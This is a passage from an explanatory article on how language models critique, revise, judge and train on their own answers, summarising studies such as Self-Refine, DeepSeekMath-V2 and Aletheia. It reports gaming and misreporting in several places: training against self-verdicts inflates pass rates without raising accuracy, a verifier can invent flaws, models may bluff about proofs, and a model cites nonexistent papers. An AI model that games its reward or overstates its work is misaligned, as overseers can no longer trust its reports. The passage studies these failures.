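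The same judge does no harm if the model ignores the old answer and starts again. A fresh answer is right with probability *p*, so *f* = *p* and *b* = 1 − *p*, and the change becomes *p*(1 − *p*)(*T* + *N* − 1), the same as the best-of-two gain. In the example, the model gains 27 right answers and loses 18. The damage therefore comes from rewrites that are worse than fresh attempts. This is a real risk when the critique describes a flaw that doesn't exist. Step 4 can undo the damage only if the judge picks the original answer over the rewrite, even though it has just rejected the original.

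### Rewriting summaries

Saunders and colleagues had each of their trained models write several critiques of a summary, then rewrite the summary using the critique it scored as most helpful. The model then kept whichever version it estimated was less likely to have flaws. The researchers compared this procedure with direct rewriting, which uses no critique, and with picking the best of eight new summaries.

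Only the larger models improved their summaries much by rewriting, with or without a critique. When the researchers removed the option of keeping the original, the small models did exceptionally badly at rewriting from critiques.

Even in large models, rewriting from a critique seemed to beat direct rewriting only when the model selected a good critique from several. With roughly equal computation, choosing among critiques worked about as well as choosing among eight new summaries. Keeping the best of eight direct rewrites may have worked better than either. The results are noisy and don't clearly show that putting the flaw into words improved the final summary. Second attempts and selection could account for most of the gain.

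The researchers were mildly surprised that rewriting summaries could work as well as writing new ones, since a rewrite sometimes has to start from a poor draft. They suspected that a mixture of the two would work best with a large enough budget.

### Self-Refine

A year later, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tried rewriting with ready-made models. The same model wrote, critiqued and rewrote each answer, using a separate prompt with worked examples for each step. The feedback examples showed it how to point to particular phrases and propose a concrete change. Each rewriting prompt also contained the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. The cycle of feedback and rewriting ran for at most four rounds.

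In one example, a user says they are interested in playing table tennis, and the model replies that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback is that the reply contains no information about table tennis and shows little understanding of what the user needs. In its rewrite, the model mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, then asks whether the user has played before.

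The table gives scores for a single answer and for the result of the loop.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue replies | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code more readable | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Using a long list of concepts in a text | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
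| Making code faster | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. The two dialogue scores are shares of the same head-to-head comparisons, so they add up to 100. GPT-4's rewritten replies won about 75% of the time, and 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4 also judged those comparisons, although its preferences largely agreed with people's.

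Two further tests suggest that the feedback helped. When ChatGPT rewrote without feedback, it scored zero on reversing sentiment, compared with 31.2 with generic feedback and 43.2 with specific feedback. For making code faster, though, specific feedback added less than three points. People also compared the loop's output with four plain samples from ChatGPT and preferred it to all four, so even choosing the best sample would not have matched the loop.

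Mathematics scores barely improved because the model couldn't find its errors. ChatGPT said that everything looked good for 94% of the solutions. Gains rose above five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. The rewriter mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

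### Worse answers after self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. The benchmarks were GSM8K, the multiple-choice test CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. For comparison, another version used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right.

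| Model and benchmark | First answer | After two rounds, no outside help | With correct answers deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The last column isn't evidence of self-correction, because stopping at the right answer requires a perfect judge. Rewriting then can't make a right answer wrong, and even random guessing raises the score. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random option it hadn't tried, two attempts would have found the right one half the time and raised its score to about 88%.

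Without that protection, GPT-3.5 changed more GSM8K answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In one problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, and the task is to calculate what he spends on them in 30 days if four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When it was then prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in its calculation and changed the answer to a wrong one.

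That prompt presupposes an error, but more neutral prompts didn't help either. GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.5% on GSM8K at first and between 88% and 91% after reviewing its answers, whichever of three prompts the researchers used. These small drops could be due to chance, since the researchers tested most models on only 200 questions per benchmark, which makes each question worth half a point. Llama-2-70B's drop from 62% to 36.5%, after two rounds of review with one of the prompts, is far too large to be chance.

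### Why the two studies differ

The studies hardly conflict on mathematics. Self-Refine gained at most 0.2 points, and few answers changed because the feedback was usually that the solution was correct. Huang's prompts led to more changes, many of which made the answers worse.

Self-Refine's large gains came from open-ended tasks. A dull reply about table tennis can be improved in many ways, and adding a detail seldom ruins it, so *f* is high and *b* is low in the formula. Changing the result of a correct sum, however, always makes it wrong. Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning and accepted that self-correction might help with style or safety, where models may be better at judging their own answers.

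Prompts explain another part of the difference. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them. In the feedback step, the model had to identify the missing concepts, so it had better instructions for the second attempt. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, ChatGPT covered 81.8% of the concepts in a single attempt, more than the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after rewriting. Applying the Self-Refine loop to the new drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

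Huang and colleagues found that RCI and Reflexion, two methods reported to improve reasoning, used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, and that the improvement disappeared without those answers.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" compares debate with majority voting on GSM8K, using nine GPT-3.5 responses per question for each method. In debate, three copies of the model read and criticise one another's answers. After two rounds, debate scored 83.0%, up from 76.7% for a single answer. Taking the most common of nine separate answers, with no criticism, scored 88.2%.

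Both studies are dated because they used models from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length and check their work as they went. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of openly available models. They found that the models, including those without special training in long reasoning, often recovered within the same answer. But the tests on DeepSeek-R1 showed that recovering from a planted error can be easier for a model than noticing its own.

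### Tests, sources and other outside signals

Researchers have largely stopped relying on unaided self-correction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that almost every new system for refining outputs tied its critique to an outside signal, such as the result of running a program, a retrieved document, a hallucination detector or a logic solver. Papers on unaided, or intrinsic, self-correction had become rare. These findings reflect what researchers choose to build, so they are weaker evidence of what current models can do unaided than a direct measurement would be.

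Outside signals help because they can change the judge's error rates. If a program returns 7 for an input that should give 8, the failed test proves that something is wrong, however convincing the code looks. A search can supply a fact that the model never learned. But a signal is only as reliable as its source. When a model writes its own tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into the tests and the code, so the faulty code passes.

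More feedback also means more attempts, and the survey describes studies that try to separate the two effects. One compared real feedback on faulty code with a placebo to test whether the model benefits from the failed test or just from seeing the problem again. Another compared 34 ways of using computation at answer time, including voting, refinement and debate. The best gained 7.1 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning but used about 20 times as much computation.

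Unaided checking still has some value. According to the survey, models do better when they revisit explicit constraints than open-ended reasoning. A study of literary translation across nine models found that refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to make the translation faithful to the original.

### Agents that check their own work

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line. Programming agents get outside signals by running their own code and reading the errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) measured how well ten such agents use this ability.

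In one of its examples, the agent writes a script that waits for a database to start, then tests it on an address that includes a port number. The command line reports that no database called "db:5432" exists. The script had treated the address as the database's name, so the agent replaces that part of the code and tests again.

To measure such checks, the researchers used language models to find the first point in each run where the agent had a complete solution. They replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment and scored the solution with the benchmark's official tests to see whether the agent's own verdict was right.

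| Measure, averaged over the ten agents | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which it found an error | 61.4% |
| Right solutions that it passed | 90.3% |
| Reported errors where the solution really was wrong | 92.7% |
| Passed solutions that really were right | 51.5% |
| Correctly detected errors that it went on to repair | 49.4% |

In the earlier notation, *T* is about 0.90 and *N* about 0.61, so these agents judge far better than chance. A pass is still weak evidence that a solution is right, because the rates imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right, and many of the wrong ones also passed.

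The agents detected and repaired roughly 30% of the wrong solutions. Repairing errors was as hard as detecting them, and the repair rate varied more, from 24% to 76% of detected errors. Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the last, and every agent improved. This result is very different from 2023, but the agents had extra time and could run programs and inspect the results, so the gain doesn't measure what they could have achieved by only rereading their code.

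### Picking one of five attempts

Best-of-*N* has also improved as judging has become more precise. The framework *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) compares attempts in pairs and scores each on a 20-level scale. It takes the probability-weighted average score, as in the earlier tests of model judges. It also averages over repeated readings and over three questions: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether there are errors in the logs.

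In one task, two attempts to speed up a database query both made it faster, but only one included a check of the results against the original query. An ordinary judge using a five-point scale gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 readings. The new method ranked the correct attempt higher in 77 of 100.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many attempts, so the method first arranges them in a ring and compares neighbours. Each attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which evens out any preference for a position. The method then compares the leaders with all the other attempts. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

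On Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks in one attempt. Choosing among five attempts raised this to 86.5%, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. The method captured a little over a third of the possible gain, but required generating five times as many attempts and then judging them. In a second test, on repairing real software, choosing among answers from three different models scored 78.2%, only slightly more than the 76.8% that the best of the three scored alone.

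The judge in both tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than GPT-5.5 and made by a different company. The results show that a judge can improve the output of a model stronger than itself, but the tests did not measure how well GPT-5.5 would choose among its own attempts.

### Writing and checking proofs

Mathematical proofs are the best current test of a model that checks itself, because an unsolved problem has no answer key and a proof in ordinary language can't be run like a program. In DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, one model does both jobs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a search that combines choosing with rewriting:

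1. The model writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight reviews, favouring those that report a problem.
3. It writes a new proof from each pair and adds the results to the pool.
4. It stops when a proof passes all 64 reviews, or after 16 rounds.

The first step alone takes 4,096 reviews. With this much reviewing, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its attempt.

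DeepSeek had to train for the ability to assess one's own proofs accurately. Before that training, a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia uses the same Gemini base model as writer, verifier and reviser. The verifier approves a proof, sends it to the reviser for small repairs, or has the writer start again. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that the model noticed flaws it had missed while writing once the verifier saw only the finished proof, without the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is.

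Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems without using any tools. The same base model scored lower without the separate verifier, even with similar or greater computation. Aletheia can also give up on a problem, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as a key feature for the researchers who work with it. On harder, doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions and got more than 82% of those right. A mathematician who must read every proof may well prefer fewer, more reliable proofs to a full set of doubtful ones.

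Research problems also require sources, and the verifier wasn't enough to get these right. Without web search, the model often cited papers that don't exist. Training it to use search greatly reduced this, but subtler errors remained, such as crediting a real 1976 paper with a theorem it doesn't contain.

The hardest test was FirstProof, a set of ten unpublished research problems, in February 2026. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent on it. Both versions offered proofs for the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Most experts judged four of the first version's proofs correct and five of the second's. Together the two versions solved all six, but that score depends on people using their own expertise to pick the better proof for each problem, rather than the system choosing for itself.

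Every proof had by then passed Aletheia's verifier and one more check by Gemini. In that last check, Gemini rejected a wrong proof of a seventh problem. It also rated one of the first version's proofs as having only fixable faults and revised it, but experts found a critical flaw in the revised proof. The proof used a rule about the shapes of spaces without establishing an extra condition that the rule requires.

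Newer systems build on the same loop. In *OSVerify*, described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real, which guards against harmful rewrites based on invented errors. Other systems let many agents share a store of established results. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that two of these, Danus and Ansatz, add a result to the store after a language model has reviewed it. If a wrong result passes review, any number of later proofs can rely on it. Formal proof checkers, which are ordinary programs that verify every step by fixed rules, nearly eliminate this risk, but someone must first translate the argument into the checker's language and check that the translated theorem is the one they meant to prove.

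## Training a model on its own judgements

Choosing among answers and rewriting them leave the model itself unchanged, so a developer pays for the extra samples and reviews on every question. If the developer trains the model on its judgements instead, it might write better answers at the first attempt. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model judges them.
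3. The developer discards the answers that score badly, or gives them less weight.
4. The developer trains the model to make the remaining answers more likely, then starts again with the new model.

### Why the gains run out

Song and colleagues name three conditions for the loop to work. The answers must vary in quality, because a model that writes the same answer every time leaves nothing to choose from. The verdicts must be informative enough to make the generation-discrimination gap positive. And the update must be faithful, meaning that the trained model performs about as well as the selected answers it learned from. If $f_t$ is the model at round *t*, *J* is average true quality, and the new model's quality differs from that of the selected answers by at most *ε*, then

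$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \;\geq\; \text{gap}(f_t) - \varepsilon$$

Step 3 can filter out low-scoring answers or just make them less likely. In one common form of reinforcement learning, training maximises the judge's score minus a penalty, scaled by *β*, for moving away from the old model. The ideal result multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score/*β*), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With *β* = 0.5, if one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. A smaller *β* comes closer to keeping only the top-scoring answers.

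Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. When the 7B model judged by the probability of the word "Correct" instead, the gap nearly vanished after one round. On the harder MATH problems, the gap lasted about four rounds.

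Part of the early gain in accuracy came from the 7B and 14B models learning to put the final answer in the format that the marking program expected, rather than from judging. After one round, both models scored higher than their starting accuracy plus the gap, which faithful copying of the selected answers can't explain.

The earlier example, in which filtering raised accuracy from 40% to 64%, shows why accuracy stops improving once the gap is used up. A model trained faithfully on the accepted answers is right 64% of the time without filtering, but its wrong answers are now the kinds that the judge accepts. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it accepts everything the new model writes, and filtering leaves accuracy at 64%. If the judge had kept the same error rates, accuracy would have risen to 83% in the next round and 93% in the one after. Real verdicts on the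 same answer vary from one reading to the next, which may be why the gap takes a few rounds to close.

The variety of answers also shrank. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@*k*, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* answers is right. Over the rounds, pass@*k* rose for small *k* but fell for large *k*, so the model became more reliable on some questions while losing rare correct answers to others. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and gives a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If the judge accepts only that wrong answer, training makes it the model's usual reply, and even a hundred attempts may no longer include the right one.

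Two further tests support this explanation. The variety of the 7B model's answers didn't decline when Song and colleagues filtered them with the true labels, but it did when they used the 72B model as the judge. A stronger judge still makes mistakes, and the smaller model can settle on the wrong answers that pass.

### Critiques, scores and agreement

The main designs differ in which of the judge's outputs they use. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses critiques, revisions and preferences. The developers write a list of principles for good answers. In the first stage, the model answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the model chooses the better of two answers according to a principle. The developers use these choices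 to train a separate scoring model, whose scores serve as the reward for further training.

In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) credit Constitutional AI with showing that models can evaluate outputs against written principles. The principles add some outside information, because people decide what the model should look for. But Tayal and colleagues warn that internal feedback can't identify facts the model doesn't know.

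In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues, a model writes several answers to each instruction and scores them itself. Training then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The new model writes and scores the next batch, so the scoring changes along with the answers. Song and colleagues say the paper's results are consistent with their own finding that the gains run out after two or three rounds.

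Longer training can waste computation, and it may also teach the model to write errors that its judge shares or overlooks. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), training a model against its own verdicts raised the share of answers that passed from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy rose at first and later collapsed while the reward kept rising. Including the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

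### Training the writer and the judge to agree

A third design checks for agreement between the two roles. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example in which ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

Li and colleagues designed their tests so that a judge couldn't always agree with the writer by approving everything. For some tasks, they asked the model for a wrong answer about half the time, and the judge had to reject it. For others, the judge had to choose between two texts in random order. Guessing would give 50% agreement. GPT-4 reached 76%, and Alpaca-30B, a much weaker open model, reached 60%. Agreement was around 90% for general knowledge questions but close to chance for some less familiar tasks.

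The training method keeps the pairs in which the model accepts its own answer and discards the rest. Suppose someone asks the model to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that the total is 52. If the model proposes 4 × 7 + 3 × 11 and then rejects it as incorrect, the method drops the pair, which removes a wrong answer, since the total is 61. If the model proposes 1 × 19 + 3 × 11 and accepts it, the method keeps the pair. The developer trains the model on both the answers and the verdicts in the remaining pairs, then uses the new model to collect more.

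Training Alpaca-30B on examples where its answers and its verdicts on them agreed raised the rate of agreement from 60% to over 90%. Averaged over six tasks, the quality of its answers improved by about 15% and the accuracy of its verdicts by about 6%, without any labelled data. The improvement in agreement also carried over to writing styles absent from training. However, agreement is only indirect evidence of truth, because a wrong answer that the model wrongly confirms also passes the filter, and training on it makes both mistakes more likely.

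Rodriguez and colleagues train the writer to rank answers in the same order as the judge. Their method, FLORA, takes two answers to one prompt and uses the pair only if the judge's scores for them are clearly different. If the judge prefers *y*⁺ to *y*⁻, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)$$

where *s* is the writer's score, corrected for how common each text is, and *σ* is a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the writer's score for *y*⁺ rises above its score for *y*⁻.

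FLORA also uses some true labels. It drops a pair when a label contradicts the judge's preference, and it trains the model directly on labelled answers and verdicts. The table shows how often the writer's corrected score was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one.

| Model and task | Before training | Training on labels alone | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B, following instructions | 69.3% | 73.1% | 79.6% |
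| Gemma-4-31b, writing code | 72.9% | 84.5% | 94.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, writing code | 65.7% | 94.1% | 88.9% |

Ordinary training on the labels accounts for much of the gain on code, and for one model it worked better than FLORA. The results also depend on the form of the correction. The table gives the better of two versions in each case, and with the other version Qwen ranked instruction-following answers worse than before training. The judge's verdicts were at least as accurate after the writer improved as they were before.

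These figures describe how the model ranks answers that the researchers supplied. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't show that the model's own first answers improved, which is what a user would notice.

### Learning to check

If a weak judge limits the loop, a developer can train the judge. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. The first rewarded a model for a correct final answer. The second gave the model a problem and one of its own solutions, and rewarded it only for correctly judging whether the solution was right.

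With the second method, a model could earn a good reward early in training by rejecting every solution, because most solutions are wrong at that stage. Chen and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They also left out problems that the model never solved and drew solutions from many problems.

Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps. The researchers then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and had them judge solutions that another model had written.

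| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problems solved** | | | |
| Trained to write | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Trained to check | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| **Average length of a solution, in tokens** | | | |
| Trained to write | 1,604 | 3,273 | 4,458 |
| Trained to check | 1,227 | 1,936 | 1,152 |
| **Correct verdicts on another model's solutions** | | | |
| Before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
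| Trained to write | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Trained to check | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

Training models to check solutions improved their problem-solving about as much as training them to solve problems did, and their solutions were shorter. Training only to solve problems barely improved the two smaller models' verdicts or made them worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems better doesn't make a model better at checking itself. The 7B model fits that conclusion less well, because training it to solve problems improved its verdicts on the other model's solutions by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training it to check.

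Some differences also don't show in the averages. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, the 7B model solved 18.1% after training to write solutions and 11.7% after training to check them.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models trained to check catch errors as they reason and so produce less needless rechecking. To test this, they planted mistakes in the opening steps of a solution and asked models to continue it. The model trained to check recovered more often than the one trained to write. Another likely reason is that models often solve a problem themselves to judge an answer, so training to check may include a lot of practice at solving.

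Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best overall results for the 1.5B and 7B models, at 22.7% and 40.3%. The 3B model scored 29.4% with alternating training, about the same as when it was trained only to check.

This training still requires correct answers, because the reward for a verdict came from comparing it with a label derived from a reference solution. The experiment shows that such labels are useful for training a model to check answers, but it covers only mathematics and models of up to seven billion parameters.

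### Rewarding an honest assessment of a proof

Labels for proofs are harder to come by, so Shao and colleagues began with people when they trained DeepSeekMath-V2. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers then trained a verifier to describe the flaws in a proof and give a score. If the expert's score was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, the reward was

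$$1 - |s' - s|$$

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the flaws it describes don't exist. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's reviews, and the researchers used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that inventing flaws lowered the reward. The average grade of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier gave those grades, so they are weaker evidence than a fresh assessment by mathematicians would be.

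The researchers next trained the proof writer. It has to produce a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, including a score. The verifier's score for the proof contributes 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how close the writer's own score is to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade for the written assessment. If that grade is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
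|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't fix a flawed proof gets a higher reward for acknowledging the flaws than for claiming the proof is correct. It gets a still higher reward if it finds and fixes the flaws before submitting the proof, since a sound proof with an accurate assessment earns four times as much as a flawed proof with an accurate assessment.

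The scheme measures honesty as agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses an error in a proof, the writer receives 1.00 for rating the proof perfect and 0.76 for scoring it 0. The scheme therefore depends on the verifier still detecting the writer's errors as they become subtler.

To keep the verifier ahead of the proof generator, Shao and colleagues use more computation to judge each new proof. The verifier reviews the proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every review that reports a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the label is 1. Otherwise the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert. The labelled proofs then become training data for the next verifier.

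If each reading has an independent 10% chance of catching a subtle error, 20 readings have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. The meta-verifier can then remove many false alarms, since confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. But more readings don't help with errors that the verifier can't detect.

In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The loop could continue longer than the one on GSM8K, partly because it started from expert scores and partly because combining many reviews gives better judgements than a single verdict from the model. Shao and colleagues don't report how much each contributed.

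### Self-generated feedback against the truth

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) measures how much a model loses by relying on its own feedback. The study used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were a knight, both would be knights, but then Ann's statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. A program can generate such puzzles with any number of people and a single correct solution.

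The researchers trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. In the simplest version, a model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The researchers labelled a solution good or bad only when enough of the verdicts agreed, then trained the model to prefer the good ones. In a second version, the model criticised and revised its solutions, and the researchers trained it on the cases where its verdict changed from incorrect to correct. For comparison, a third version used the puzzles' true solutions to label the model's answers.

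| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own critiques and revisions | True solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 12B model did almost as well when trained on its own verdicts as when trained on the ground truth. That result may not generalise, because Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% with either kind of self-generated feedback, compared with 30.6% with true solutions. The column for the models' own verdicts also slightly overstates the gains, because it shows only the best of four levels of required agreement. At the other three levels, the 1B model ended up worse than it started.

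The judges' error rates help explain the difference between sizes. On 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the untrained 4B model had *T* = 0.52 and *N* = 0.58, while the 1B model had *T* = 0.32 and *N* = 0.70. Because its *T* + *N* was only 1.02, the 1B model could gain almost nothing from filtering. It also rejected about two thirds of the right solutions, which left few good examples to learn from.

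After one round of training, the 4B model's rates rose to 0.62 and 0.82. Its judging therefore improved even though it trained only on solutions, which doesn't fully agree with the finding by Chen and colleagues. Because there were only 100 examples, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Out of 100 solutions by the 4B model, a single revision corrected 27 wrong ones and spoiled 12 right ones, raising the number of right solutions from 59 to 74. The 1B model spoiled nearly as many solutions as it corrected, especially on harder puzzles. A model this small can make a correct solution wrong, judge the result to be correct, and then train on its own mistake.

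Further rounds brought smaller gains. The 4B model reached 44.1% after three rounds of training on its own verdicts, still below the result of one round with true solutions. It reached 44.8% when the second round used puzzles with four or five people instead of repeating the easier ones.

Self-training mostly made the 4B model more consistent at solving puzzles it could already solve sometimes. Over three rounds, its accuracy with one attempt rose by 13 points, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely moved, from 78.0% to 78.8%. Song and colleagues saw a similar measure fall. Self-training did not enable the model to solve many new problems in either study.

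The benefit was also smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues had the 4B model judge its answers to 20,000 questions, mostly mathematical, some of which asked for proofs or explanations that no program could check. Training on these verdicts raised its score by 1.6 points on a set of MATH problems and 2.9 points on word problems with tables, but left its GSM8K score about the same. Doubling the self-generated data brought little further improvement and slightly lowered some scores.

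If true solutions are scarce, it may matter when a developer uses them. The 4B model reached 53.3% when it trained on its own verdicts for the easy puzzles and then on true solutions for the harder ones. It scored the same when it had true solutions at both stages. With true solutions only for the easy puzzles, it reached at most 48.0%.

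## When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

A model's own verdicts can't correct a mistake that it makes both when it writes and when it judges, though true solutions can. This is the main threat to the fourth premise, that the judge's approval reflects real quality.

How serious this is depends on why an answer is wrong. Some errors are slips, which a second look has a good chance of catching. For example, a model might write 17 × 6 = 112 in a long solution but answer 102 if asked for that product alone. Other errors come from false beliefs, meaning that the model gives the same wrong answer as writer and as judge. If the claim that bats are blind is common in its training text, the model may write it and then approve it.

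Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, 200 contain slips and 200 repeat false beliefs. Its judge accepts every right answer and catches 80% of the slips and 10% of the false beliefs.

| | Right answers | Slips | False beliefs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 600 | 200 | 200 | 60% |
| After one reading | 600 | 40 | 180 | 73% |
| After a second reading | 600 | 8 | 162 | 78% |

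After one reading, 82% of the remaining errors are false beliefs. The second reading therefore catches only 23% of the errors still present, compared with 45% for the first, although the judge hasn't changed. A developer who saw rejections fall from 180 to 50 might conclude that the answers were nearly all correct, when 22% of them were still wrong. The table probably overstates how many errors the second reading catches, because it gives each false belief a fresh 10% chance of rejection, whereas a model that has approved a claim once is likely to approve it again.

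### Arithmetic and common misconceptions

Luo and colleagues found signs of this difference in 2023. They had PaLM-2 models of five sizes answer questions from GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a programming benchmark, then judge their own answers. The larger models judged their arithmetic more accurately. On the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, models of every size judged about as accurately as guessing would. Luo and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic errors were mostly slips in reasoning or calculation, while the TruthfulQA errors came from misconceptions that also affected the judging.

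The researchers didn't test this explanation, and a score near chance doesn't prove that a model has a false belief. Models of every size also judged their own code poorly, probably because it's hard to tell whether a program works without running it. The test was also harder than everyday use because, for the mathematics and TruthfulQA questions, the researchers picked each model's most common wrong answer, which favours errors the model tends to repeat.

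The particular misconceptions in TruthfulQA may matter less now. When Zhou tested Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, 89% of its answers to these questions were truthful from the start. Training it on its own verdicts didn't make the judge overstate its accuracy.

### Favouring its own text

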